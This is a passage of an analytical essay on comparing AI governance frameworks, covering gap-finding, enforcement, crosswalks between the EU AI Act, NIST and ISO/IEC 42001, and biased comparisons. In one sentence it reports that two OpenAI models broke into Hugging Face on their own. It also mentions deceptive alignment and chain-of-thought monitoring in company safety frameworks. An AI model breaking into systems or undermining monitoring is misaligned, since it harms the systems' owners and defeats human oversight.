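Labels can be more reliable when different kinds of model agree on them. Pitis and colleagues labelled their training data with two models from different families and used a third to settle disagreements. In a blind check of 69 items, these labels matched the majority of three human annotators 88.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the original labels, which came from a single model. About one label in nine still differed from the human majority, and human labels were needed to detect this. *AIReg-Bench*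 (2025) also used labels from legal experts to test how well ten models judge compliance with the EU AI Act.

Small error rates matter a lot for union coverage, because a single mark makes a topic count as covered. If a topic is absent from all 684 federal documents and the model wrongly marks 1% of them at random, it will produce about seven false marks on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.9%. Even an error rate of 0.1% would hide the gap about half the time. Multi-agent risks have only nine marks in the federal study, not many more than a 1% error rate would produce. Somebody should read all nine documents before calling the topic covered.

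## Deciding whether an empty cell is a real gap

A comparison table can hide a gap by wrongly marking a topic as covered, or show a gap that doesn't exist because its author missed a relevant passage. Suppose a table has a row on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and the cell for a company's safety policy is empty. The policy may omit the risk, but it may also cover it under another name or leave it to a separate document. The author has to rule out the last two possibilities before calling the empty cell a gap.

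### Six explanations for an empty cell

1. The framework uses another term. A passage that meets the row's definition settles this, whatever words it uses. Searching for synonyms helps, but somebody also has to read the parts of the document where the topic would belong.
2. The topic lies outside the framework's purpose. The evidence is the document's own statement of scope. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains.
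3. Another framework or a general law covers the topic. The author needs the specific article, and has to check that it is in force and applies to the same people.
4. The drafters left the topic out on purpose. Earlier drafts, committee reports and accounts of the negotiations can show this, but silence in the final text can't.
5. The coder missed it. To find out, a second person reads the whole document, annexes included, without seeing the first person's marks.
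6. Nothing covers the topic. No single document can prove this. The evidence is a thorough search that finds nothing, once the author has ruled out a synonym, a missed passage and a rule elsewhere.

The next step depends on why the cell is empty. If the coder missed a passage or didn't recognise it, the author adds it to the cell. If another framework contains the rule, the cell stays empty but the row is no longer a gap. If the topic is outside the document's scope, there may still be a gap, so the author has to keep searching in other documents.

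An empty cell can have more than one explanation. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, negotiators settled the AI Act's national security exemption in the final stages of their talks, and other laws may limit its effect. Recital 24 of the Act justifies the military exclusion partly because defence policy is subject to public international law. An empty cell for military AI under the AI Act is therefore correct and deliberate, but it is weak evidence that no rules apply to military AI.

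A deliberate omission can also be a real gap. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its cell in a row for outside audits would be empty. An earlier version would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Early proposals also included a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, and the final law is narrower. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill was weaker after the tech industry lobbied against it.

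Some changes narrowed the bill, but at least one broadened it. The earlier version counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, while the enacted text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lowers that figure to 50. Still, legislators dropped compulsory audits in 2025, so anyone who now proposes them in California as a new idea should explain why legislators would accept them.

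### Why an absence claim needs a recorded search and a date

A topic's name can change between versions of a framework, which can leave a comparison table out of date. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced an approach to "deceptive alignment" that included automated monitoring of a model's reasoning. The next version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, put the topic under "misalignment" and "instrumental reasoning". It suggested automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) in high-stakes uses inside the company, but called the whole section "illustrative only".

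Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, moves the topic again, to "stealth and situational awareness". The commitment is also firmer. Once a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the risk from misalignment, and will add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it judges the remaining risk from internal use unacceptable. A researcher who searched the relevant section of either later version for "deceptive alignment" would find nothing, even though the September 2025 version contains a suggestion that became a commitment seven months later.

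How much an unsuccessful search proves depends on how good the search is. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a rule exists somewhere in the corpus, and let r be the chance that the search would find an existing rule. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a rule exists anyway is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If p is 50%, the chance falls to 17% when r is 80%, but only to 33% when r is 50%. An author can estimate r by running the same search on topics whose rules are already known and calculating the share of those rules it finds.

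A usable claim that a rule is missing might read, "On 1 December 2026, two readers found no rule on cross-border response to AI emergencies in these 21 documents." The comparison should list the document versions, languages, search terms and definition of the table row next to the claim so that others can repeat the search. If a rule appears the following week, the claim will be out of date but still correct about what was found on 1 December.

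### Franklin's matrix

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, which Covi Franklin posted on 15 April 2026, makes the strongest case that AI rules are missing rather than scattered. Franklin chose 21 frameworks for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to the most advanced AI. Franklin then scored each framework on 29 risks, giving 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions backed by enforcement.

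The average score over all 609 cells is 0.64. Franklin also groups the risks into eight categories, which gives 168 broader cells. Of these, 58% count as unaddressed, 30% as mentioned only, 10% as having provisions and 2% as having provisions with enforcement. The post gives the average for each category and some scores for individual frameworks. A dash means the post gives no figure.

| Category | Average of 21 frameworks | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU AI Act |
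|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| Information | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 | – |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 | – |

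OpenAI's safety framework scores 2.0 on security and conflict. Franklin concludes that voluntary company policies address the risks of advanced AI better than the most comprehensive binding law does, but neglect risks that the companies help cause, such as market concentration and job losses.

These figures can't all be right. Franklin writes that no company framework scores 3 on any risk, but an average of 2.3 requires at least one 3. Franklin also calls 2.3 the highest score anywhere in the matrix, yet 2% of the broader cells score 3. The split into 58%, 30%, 10% and 2% gives an average score of 0.56, but the mean of the eight category averages is 0.63. Converting averages to whole scores may have lost some coverage. If a 0.3 became a 0, for instance, some cells counted as unaddressed would contain a mention. The contrast between technical and economic risks is probably large enough to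 remain after corrections of this size.

### What the average hides

The average for a risk falls whenever a framework leaves that risk to others, even if one of the others deals with it fully. If one law scores 3 and the other 20 frameworks score 0, the average is 0.14. The average is also 0.14 if three of the 21 frameworks mention the risk in passing, scoring 1 each, and the rest score 0.

The overall average is just as ambiguous. An average of 0.64 over 609 cells amounts to about 390 points. Each risk's row can hold at most 63 points, since each of the 21 frameworks can score up to 3. All the points could therefore fit into seven rows, leaving 22 risks unmentioned in any framework and union coverage at 24%. Or they could give every row four 3s, with some left over, and union coverage would be 100% even on the strictest threshold. An average of 3.0 would be an odd goal, because every document,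 including a law about online platforms, would have to regulate all 29 risks.

The highest score in each row distinguishes these cases. If it is 0, no framework addresses the topic. If it is 1, at least one framework raises the topic as a concern, but none sets a rule. If it is 2 or 3 and the row's average is low, a few frameworks set rules and the rest don't address the topic.

The printed figures are enough for this calculation in only two of the eight categories, and for none of the 29 separate risks. On alignment and control, the highest score is 2.3 and the average is 1.04. On security and conflict, the highest is 2.3 and the average is 0.73. Both look like a division of labour, in which a few specialised documents go into detail. But a category score is itself an average, so either category could still contain an empty row.

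Google DeepMind's zero on economic risks is also less serious than it looks. Google limits its framework to severe risks from highly capable models and leaves other risks to its other policies, so most of that category is out of scope. Franklin's complaint that the companies' detailed safety policies give a misleading impression of complete coverage is still valid, but it concerns how people read these documents.

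### The eleven nearly empty rows

Franklin reports "near-zero coverage" across all 21 frameworks for 11 of the 29 risks (38%) and names five of them: monitoring for deceptive alignment, protocols for autonomous escalation, macroprudential regulation of AI, safeguards against capability atrophy, and crisis coordination. A low average is much better evidence of absent coverage for these 11 risks, because almost no framework can have scored high on them.

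The other 18 rows are different. If the eleven rows contribute almost nothing to the overall average of 0.64, the 18 average about 1.03 (0.64 × 29 / 18). A row averages 1 if all 21 frameworks mention the risk and none has a rule, but also if seven have enforceable provisions and fourteen are silent. Telling these cases apart requires reading the individual scores. If all 18 rows turned out to have real provisions, union coverage would be at least 62%, so most of the risks would be covered, though many would not.

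The five named rows also don't all hold up equally well. The row on monitoring for deceptive alignment isn't empty, because the version of Google's framework in force on the day of the post suggested such monitoring. Franklin may well have counted it. If Google scored 2 and everyone else scored 0, the row would still average only 0.10, which is near zero but not empty. The row also names a remedy instead of a risk, so a framework that restricted what a deceptive model could do, without monitoring it, would deserve a 0.

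The post doesn't define autonomous escalation, but the term presumably refers to AI systems that escalate an armed conflict. If so, the AI Act's military exemption explains one of the empty cells. An author would have to search the law of armed conflict and the rules of national armed forces before calling the row a gap.

Macroprudential regulation protects the economy as a whole from shocks. Franklin suggests requiring companies to report large AI-driven changes to their workforce, much as banks report large exposures. No AI framework seems to require this, but a table of AI documents leaves out the powers of central banks and competition authorities. Franklin acknowledges that the outcome depends partly on how well "non-AI policies and institutions" adapt.

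A separate corpus gives some support for treating capability atrophy, the loss of human skills through reliance on AI, as a real gap. In its pilot study of AGORA, CSET lists a related topic, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, among the three least covered. The agreement is useful evidence because the two studies used different lists of risks and different coders. But both corpora consist of documents about AI, so neither would show what education or labour law does about the problem.

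Crisis coordination looks most like a real gap, although the post is inconsistent about whether the topic has its own row. Franklin found no standing mechanism for responding to an AI emergency that affects several countries, whereas aviation, nuclear accidents and financial crises each have an international body with protocols. Events since April fit that finding. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

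Better incident reporting would have fixed that failure, but it wouldn't create a joint response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November campaigners were still asking EU leaders to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A proper search would still have to cover general emergency and cybersecurity agreements.

A row of all zeros, such as AI welfare in the 684 federal documents, supports a firmer claim than any of these near-zero averages.

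### Coverage for one actor

Union coverage, which replaces the average with the highest score, shows what somebody has written down but can greatly overstate how well people are protected. It counts a topic as covered even if the only rule is one company's policy. Anthropic's policy doesn't bind Google, and neither company's policy binds a laboratory in another country. Google expects its own framework to reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

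Coverage for one actor corrects for this by counting only the frameworks that apply to a given company a. A(a) is the fraction of the n dimensions on which at least one of those frameworks scores at or above the threshold t. It can't exceed union coverage, since it uses a subset of the same frameworks. Counting only frameworks that an authority can enforce against the company gives a lower figure, its enforceable coverage.

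Deciding which frameworks apply takes care. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that put AI on the EU market, as well as foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output is used there (*Article 2 Scope*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision). But it exempts research and development done before a system or model reaches the market, according to the European Commission.

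Consider an American developer of large models. The four frameworks in this example are invented and much simpler than real ones.

| Dimension | EU law | State law | Own policy | Competitor's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | yes | yes | no | no |
| Incident reports | yes | yes | no | no |
| Inspection by a regulator | yes | no | no | no |
| Summary of training data | yes | no | no | no |
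| Tests for weapons-related abilities | no | no | yes | yes |
| Protection of models from theft | no | no | yes | yes |
| Monitoring of models used in-house | no | no | no | yes |
| Cross-border emergency response | no | no | no | no |

Together, the frameworks cover seven of the eight dimensions, or 88%. But only the competitor's policy covers monitoring of in-house models, and that policy never applies to this developer. The rest of the coverage depends on whether the developer sells its models in Europe.

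| Measure | Sells in the EU | No sales or use in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Union coverage | 88% | 88% |
| Coverage for this developer | 75% | 50% |
| Enforceable coverage | 50% | 25% |

The second developer has promised to test for weapons-related abilities and to protect its models from theft, but nobody can enforce either promise. If a third developer has no safety policy and works in a country without AI laws, its coverage is 0%, while union coverage remains 88%. The lowest coverage among capable developers matters more than the average for harms that one careless company could cause by itself, such as the theft of a model that helps people make weapons.

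This reply weakens the claim that AI governance is merely fragmented, but a missing duty doesn't always mean that no rule exists. The example includes a rule on in-house monitoring that a legislature could copy into law, but nobody has yet written one on emergency response.

### Rules that nobody enforces

A table of topics can be full even if nobody can enforce the rules in it. A dimension lacks enforcement for a company when a framework that applies to the company has a specific provision on that dimension, but no authority can currently make the company comply. In the example, two of the eight dimensions lack enforcement for the developer that stays out of Europe. To find such cases, an author needs to record who can enforce each duty, against whom and since when, and whether they have ever done so.

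Franklin's scale usefully includes enforcement. The few 3s are almost all in the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Franklin argues that another voluntary framework would add little because the shortage is in the means to monitor, audit and punish. He suggests something like nuclear inspection, with regulators' technical staff able to examine a laboratory's internal safety work.

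The line between voluntary and enforceable is less sharp than these scores imply. Under SB 53, a large developer that does not follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. If the state law in the example worked the same way and the developer's promises were in its published framework, enforceable coverage would rise from 25% to 50%. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

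This kind of enforcement depends on what the company has promised, so a developer can keep its legal exposure low by promising little. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices and has the government check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach as a first step, but also calls for California to build its evaluation capacity and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The framework a developer publishes to comply with the law may differ from its better-known voluntary policy, so an author has to check which document the penalty applies to.

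Authorities have become more active since Franklin's post. California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections, as Gao explains. It can also restrict market access and fine providers, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In April 2026, a coder reading the Act could reasonably have given these duties a 3, although nobody could yet impose the fines. A table of topics would have shown "yes"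 both before and after enforcement began.

A regulator also needs staff to use its legal powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Uuk describes an open letter from that month urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

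National enforcement is further behind. Member states' authorities will do much of the work on high-risk systems. But Gao, citing the European Parliament's think tank, reports that only eight of the 27 states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

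## Mapping individual requirements from one framework to another

*Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024) explains that the EU AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct call for different documents, although a topic table would give both a tick for documentation. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, while the code calls for them to document their datasets but not to publish anything in a standard form. The Act also requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, whereas the code only recommends keeping records of them. The topic table wouldn't show which additional documents a company that follows the code must write to comply with the Act.

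A crosswalk matches individual requirements instead of topics, and it takes much longer to make than a topic table. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has 72 detailed outcomes and ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, which makes 2,736 possible pairs. A crosswalk is worth the effort for someone who has finished the work for one framework and wants to know what remains for another. A topic table is enough to find out whether any rule on a topic exists.

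### NIST's method

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024, NIST IR 8477) describes how NIST makes crosswalks. NIST developed the method for cybersecurity and privacy, but it should work for other kinds of text.

Their main complaint is that many mappings never state how two items are related. Suppose a mapping links one standard's rule on identity governance to NIST's control on managing user accounts. The two could be equivalent, one could be part of the other or a precondition for it, or they could merely overlap. Readers have to study both documents to find out, so the mapping only saves them the time of finding the right passages.

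The method has three steps:

1. State the use. This means recording who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of item it links, in which direction, and how complete it will be. An AI example might be "Compliance staff who already follow NIST's framework need to know which AI Act duties that work helps them meet."
2. Choose a relationship style, meaning a fixed set of labels for the links.
3. Evaluate each pair and write down the reason for its label. It is best to start with a sample and have other experts review it, because one person's labels may be biased or inconsistent. Checking the pairs in the opposite direction can also turn up links that the mapper missed.

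A mapping's completeness matters to anyone using it to find gaps. Scarfone and colleagues advise most mappers to record only the strongest direct links, because including many weak ones would make the mapping useless. An item with no link in such a crosswalk may still have a weak counterpart in the other framework, so it isn't necessarily a gap.

The level of detail in a mapping also matters. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) links ISO/IEC 42001 to AI Verify, a testing framework from Singapore. It matches all five ISO controls on resources, including data and staff, to a single numbered item in AI Verify. A company that has dealt with that item can't tell from the crosswalk whether it has met all five controls or only one.

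### Four styles of link

In a **plain crosswalk**, each link records only that two items are related. This is quick to do and suits a mapping meant only to point readers to more information. Readers can infer what a link means only from the mapping's stated use.

**Supportive mapping.** Each link records whether one item helps to achieve another. The labels are "supports", "is supported by", "identical" (the same words), "equivalent" (the same meaning in different words), "contrary" and "no relationship". A "supports" link can also have one of three properties:

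- "Example of" means that the supporting item is one way to achieve the other, but not the only way.
- "Integral to" means that it is a necessary part of the other.
- "Precedes" means that it has to come first but isn't part of the other.

Set theory mapping treats each item as a set of contents. Item A can be a "subset of" item B, a "superset of" it, or "equal" to it. A "intersects with" B if they overlap but each contains something the other lacks. If they share nothing, there is "no relationship".

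**Structural mapping** links each parent in a hierarchy to its children, such as a chapter to its articles. These links are objective, but they show only how a document is organised.

In a set theory mapping, every link also needs a basis for the comparison, which can be the items' wording (syntactic), their meaning (semantic) or the result of carrying them out (functional). The basis can change the label. For example, two NIST frameworks have a rule on identities and credentials that differs only in the order of a few words and in the use of "users" or "individuals". The rules intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

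The set labels can't express a contradiction. Some people Howell and Ifayemi consulted worried that a duty to document certain personal data could conflict with privacy rules that require companies to keep as little of it as possible. Others disagreed, but if there is a conflict, a supportive mapping could label the pair "contrary". A set theory mapping would probably show an overlap, which a reader might take as a sign that the requirements are compatible.

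### Incident reporting in two frameworks

Under Manage 4.3, an outcome in NIST's voluntary framework, "incidents and errors are communicated to relevant AI actors, including affected communities". Organisations should also follow and document processes for tracking, responding to and recovering from AI incidents and errors.

The other is in *Article 73* of the AI Act. The European Commission's official text, as of 27 July 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to "report any serious incident to the market surveillance authorities" of the member states where it happened. Providers must then investigate the incident, assess its risk and take corrective action. The Act's rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

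Breaking the two rules into parts gives these set relations, compared by meaning:

| Part | AI Act, Article 73 | NIST, Manage 4.3 | Relation of the Act's part to NIST's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Serious incidents | Incidents and errors | Subset of |
| Who must be told | Market surveillance authorities | Relevant AI actors, including affected communities | No relationship, or subset of |
| Deadline | 15 days or less | None | No relationship |
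| Follow-up | Investigation, risk assessment, correction | Tracking, response, recovery, documentation | Intersects with |

The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, includes deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. NIST's term "incident", read in its ordinary sense, covers all of these. A wrong answer that harms nobody is an error but not a serious incident, so the events the Act covers are a subset of those NIST covers.

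The label for who must be told depends on whether a regulator counts as a "relevant AI actor". Two careful mappers could disagree about this, and readers can see why only if both have recorded their reasons. NIST's text has no counterpart to the deadline, which is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure.

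Compared as wholes, the two rules intersect, but knowing this doesn't much help a company that already follows Manage 4.3. The company needs to know that its response process will help with the investigation, but that it still has to set up a way to notify the authorities in time. Similarly, a company that complies with Article 73 may not have told the affected communities anything.

A supportive mapping comes closer to answering the company's question. In this type of mapping, Manage 4.3 "supports" Article 73 and is an "example of" a way to meet part of it. Manage 4.3 isn't "integral to" Article 73, because a company can meet the legal duty without telling affected communities. The mapping would still need a written note identifying the report and deadline that Manage 4.3 leaves out.

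Scarfone and colleagues recommend set theory mainly for items that are mostly equal or contained in one another, as in two versions of a standard. They also show how to convert set labels into supportive ones. "Equal" becomes "equivalent", and "subset of" becomes "supports" with the property "integral to". But "intersects with" can't be converted automatically because it doesn't show what overlaps, so an expert has to re-examine the pair.

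### Why links can't be chained

Suppose rule A requires actions 1 and 2, rule B requires 2 and 3, and rule C requires 3 and 4. A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C share no actions. Combining a crosswalk between A and B with one between B and C may therefore produce false links between A and C.

California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The deadline is 15 days, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack.

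California's reporting duty overlaps with Article 73 of the EU AI Act, because both laws require a company to tell an authority about a severe incident. Article 73 also overlaps with NIST's processes for response and recovery, because it requires corrective action. But reporting an incident to California and repairing the system through NIST's processes are separate tasks, and a company could do either without the other.

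Some set relations do allow a conclusion about A and C:

| A to B | B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relation | The same relation as B to C |
| Subset of | Subset of | A is a subset of C |
| Superset of | Intersects with | They share something |
| Subset of | Intersects with | Nothing |
| Subset of | Superset of | Nothing |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing |

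Even the favourable rows hold only if both links use the same basis for comparison, such as wording or effect. If A equals B in wording and B equals C in effect, A and C may match in neither. Scarfone and colleagues give a similar warning about supportive links, because each mapping has its own purpose and assumptions.

The fifth row, in which A and C are both subsets of B, is a particular problem for any catalogue used as a hub between frameworks, including the shared reference documents that some people propose. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which links NIST's AI framework to a large catalogue of security controls, labels Govern 1.3 and Govern 1.5 as subsets of the same control, a risk management programme. But Govern 1.3 is about deciding how much risk management is needed, and Govern 1.5 is about monitoring and reviewing the process later,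 so an organisation can do the first and neglect the second.

Chaining also spreads mistakes. A crosswalk on NIST's website, provided by Microsoft, links NIST's AI framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It connects the ISO section "Communication of incidents" to three NIST outcomes. One of them, Govern 4.3, concerns incidents. The others are Measure 2.1, on documenting test sets and metrics, and Measure 3.3, on letting users report problems and appeal decisions. The crosswalk does not link the section to Manage 4.3, which asks organisations to communicate incidents.

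This may be a numbering error, because the crosswalk also gives a few ISO sections the wrong titles. A program that combined this crosswalk with one between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act could still wrongly show that documenting test sets helps a company report incidents to regulators.

### Does complying with one framework satisfy the others?

Many practitioners' crosswalks imply that the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are largely interchangeable once someone has aligned them, according to Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*. This claim can be tested only in one direction at a time. For a company that complies with framework A, the share of framework B that it has already satisfied is

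s(A→B) = (requirements of B that are equal to, or subsets of, a requirement of A) / (all requirements of B)

This is a minimum, since several requirements of A may together satisfy one of B.

In an invented example, framework A has 20 requirements and framework B has 50. Each of A's requirements is linked to a different requirement in B. The two requirements are equal in ten pairs, A's is a subset of B's in six, and they intersect in four.

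| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A's requirements with any link | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| A's requirements satisfied by complying with B | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| B's requirements satisfied by complying with A | 10 of 50 (20%) |

All three figures describe the same pair of frameworks. A plain crosswalk can provide only the first figure, which does not measure how much of either framework a company has satisfied.

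Microsoft's crosswalk gives each of the 72 NIST outcomes at least one ISO link and includes all 38 ISO controls, but it doesn't label any of the links. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page, which lists the crosswalk, says that a listing doesn't imply that either document comprehensively covers the other. NIST staff check that submissions meet the listing conditions. These conditions include representing the AI framework accurately but don't mention accuracy about the other document.

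The Secure Controls Framework does label its links. Of the first 76, all for the govern function, 64 (84%) are "intersects with", 11 are "subset of" and one is "equal". Counting by NIST item is more favourable to the claim. Of the first 14 items, including the general headings, ten (71%) have at least one control that supposedly contains or equals them, so a company with all those controls in place would have satisfied those ten items.

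That figure is weaker evidence of agreement between frameworks than it appears. Govern 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about AI risk, and the mapping labels it a subset of a control on tailored strategies for developing and acquiring technology. A company could have excellent strategies of this kind without a diverse team. The only reason given for the label is the word "functional". Some of the other matches are close because the catalogue's AI controls repeat NIST's wording almost exactly. These matches show that the catalogue includes NIST's material, but they don't show that frameworks written separately have the same requirements.

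### Three comparisons of AI frameworks

Three broader studies also compare AI frameworks, but none counts how many individual requirements match.

| Study | Frameworks | What it compares | Matches and leftovers | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhiman | 3 | Eight areas of governance | All eight areas matched in all three; no count of requirements | One author; no field test |
| Howell and Ifayemi | 8 | Documentation duties by stage of a model's life | No count of either | Consultations and a workshop on early ideas |
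| West and colleagues | 3 detailed, plus a set of high-level documents | Content under NIST's four functions | No count in the summary | None described in the summary |

Dhiman's August 2026 paper is the most recent. It extracts roles, risk concepts, controls and types of evidence from the AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and sorts them into eight areas, such as data governance and human oversight. Every framework has an entry in every area, so the table shows no gaps. But the areas are so broad that the table compares topics rather than individual requirements, and Dhiman designed them to express what the three documents share.

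The entries for human oversight show how much a broad mapping can hide. The AI Act entry is Article 14, which is specifically about oversight. The ISO/IEC 42001 entry is "Annex A oversight controls", although none of the 38 controls in Annex A has oversight in its title. Microsoft's crosswalk links NIST's outcome on human oversight to ISO sections on design processes, technical documentation and information for users. These sections may well help with oversight, but someone would have to compare them with Article 14 to find out how much.

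Dhiman also works through two examples, a system that helps radiologists prioritise scans and one that scores loan applicants. In the radiology example, Dhiman treats monitoring and incident reporting as satisfying Articles 72 and 73, NIST's manage function and two ISO clauses at once. The comparison of Article 73 with Manage 4.3 suggests that this overstates the overlap, because Manage 4.3 calls for informing affected communities, which a report to the authorities doesn't do.

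The paper is more convincing about what a crosswalk can't achieve. It identifies three differences that better matching won't remove:

- Only the AI Act is binding.
- The Act regulates particular systems and the companies responsible for them. NIST's framework organises the work of managing risk, and the ISO standard governs an organisation's procedures.
- The Act mostly decides whether a system is high-risk by checking its purpose against a list, while NIST's approach measures risk in context. A loan-scoring system can be high-risk in law even if its measured risk is low, so Dhiman advises companies to record both results.

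In a report for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, Howell and Ifayemi compared eight frameworks from the US, the EU, the UK and international bodies. Their detailed table covers only four, because the others mostly contain general statements. The documents the frameworks mention most often are technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets, and incident reports.

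In September 2024, Howell and Ifayemi found no significant conflicts between the frameworks, mainly because most of the texts gave so little detail about what the requested documents should contain. This is weak evidence of agreement, since almost any document could satisfy a vague request for "meaningful information". They expected problems to appear as governments and standards bodies filled in the details. The EU has since produced its code of practice for general-purpose models, so anyone relying on the 2024 finding should repeat the comparison with the newer text.

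Two frameworks can also require the same document from different companies. The AI Act applied its strictest duties for general-purpose models from 10^25 computing operations used in training, while President Biden's executive order, since revoked, started at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations was above the European threshold but below the American one. A crosswalk needs to record whom each requirement applies to, because matching the documents alone would miss this difference.

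The third study is by West, Hubbard and Friedman of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. *Tech group provides ‘crosswalk analysis’ of AI governance frameworks* (Mitchell, 2025) reported its release in March 2025. The study compares NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify in detail, and treats high-level documents such as the Bletchley Declaration and White House executive orders separately. This is sensible because a declaration by governments has few requirements to match.

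West and colleagues conclude that the frameworks complement each other and have a lot in common. But they sort everything under the four functions of NIST's own framework, so that framework is bound to have an entry under each heading. Their conclusion is plausible as a description of the topics the frameworks cover, but without labelled links it can't show how much work a company could reuse.

None of these studies supports the claim that complying with one framework largely satisfies the others. They do suggest that a company can probably reuse much of its evidence, such as test results and incident logs. Dhiman proposes measuring how much duplicate work a shared set of controls would avoid, but hasn't yet done so.

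Neither an ISO certificate nor alignment with NIST's framework proves that a system meets the AI Act. Only the harmonised standards, which are mostly unfinished, can create a presumption that it does. By contrast, as Dhiman notes, Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let companies base a legal defence on compliance with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect, and the new version drops the defence.

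## Comparing a new framework with existing ones without overstating its novelty

Authors who propose a new framework often compare it with existing ones in a table. They choose the other frameworks and the criteria, fill in the cells, and have an interest in making their own proposal look useful. A study of bioinformatics gives an idea of how much this can matter.

In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) examined methods for cleaning up data about chemical marks on DNA. They found 19 pairs of methods that the newer method's inventors had compared and that people who had invented neither later compared again. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (95%) its inventors ran, but only 64% of the 77 later ones. So newer methods did tend to be better, but less often than their inventors' comparisons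 suggested. The survey wasn't systematic, and the person extracting the results knew which papers were which.

Authors can produce this pattern without cheating. Buchka and colleagues suggest that inventors look for a bug when their new method does badly, but accept a competitor's bad result without checking. An author comparing frameworks can do the same thing by searching their own proposal for a passage that earns a mark, but not checking further when a rival framework seems to omit the topic.

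### GovTech's comparison of ARC with six rivals

The Agentic Risk & Capability (ARC) Framework comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It helps organisations manage the risks of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as web browsers.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a framework in which a team lists an agent's components, design and capabilities (the actions it can take by itself, such as running code or making payments). A register links these to risks, and the team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. Risks that reach the organisation's thresholds need technical controls. For an imaginary agent that searches the web and writes research reports, the register gives 38 risks. Ten reach the thresholds, and the team has to adopt or adapt 17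 controls.

GovTech Singapore's *Comparison to other frameworks* sets ARC beside NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU AI Act and four frameworks about agents:

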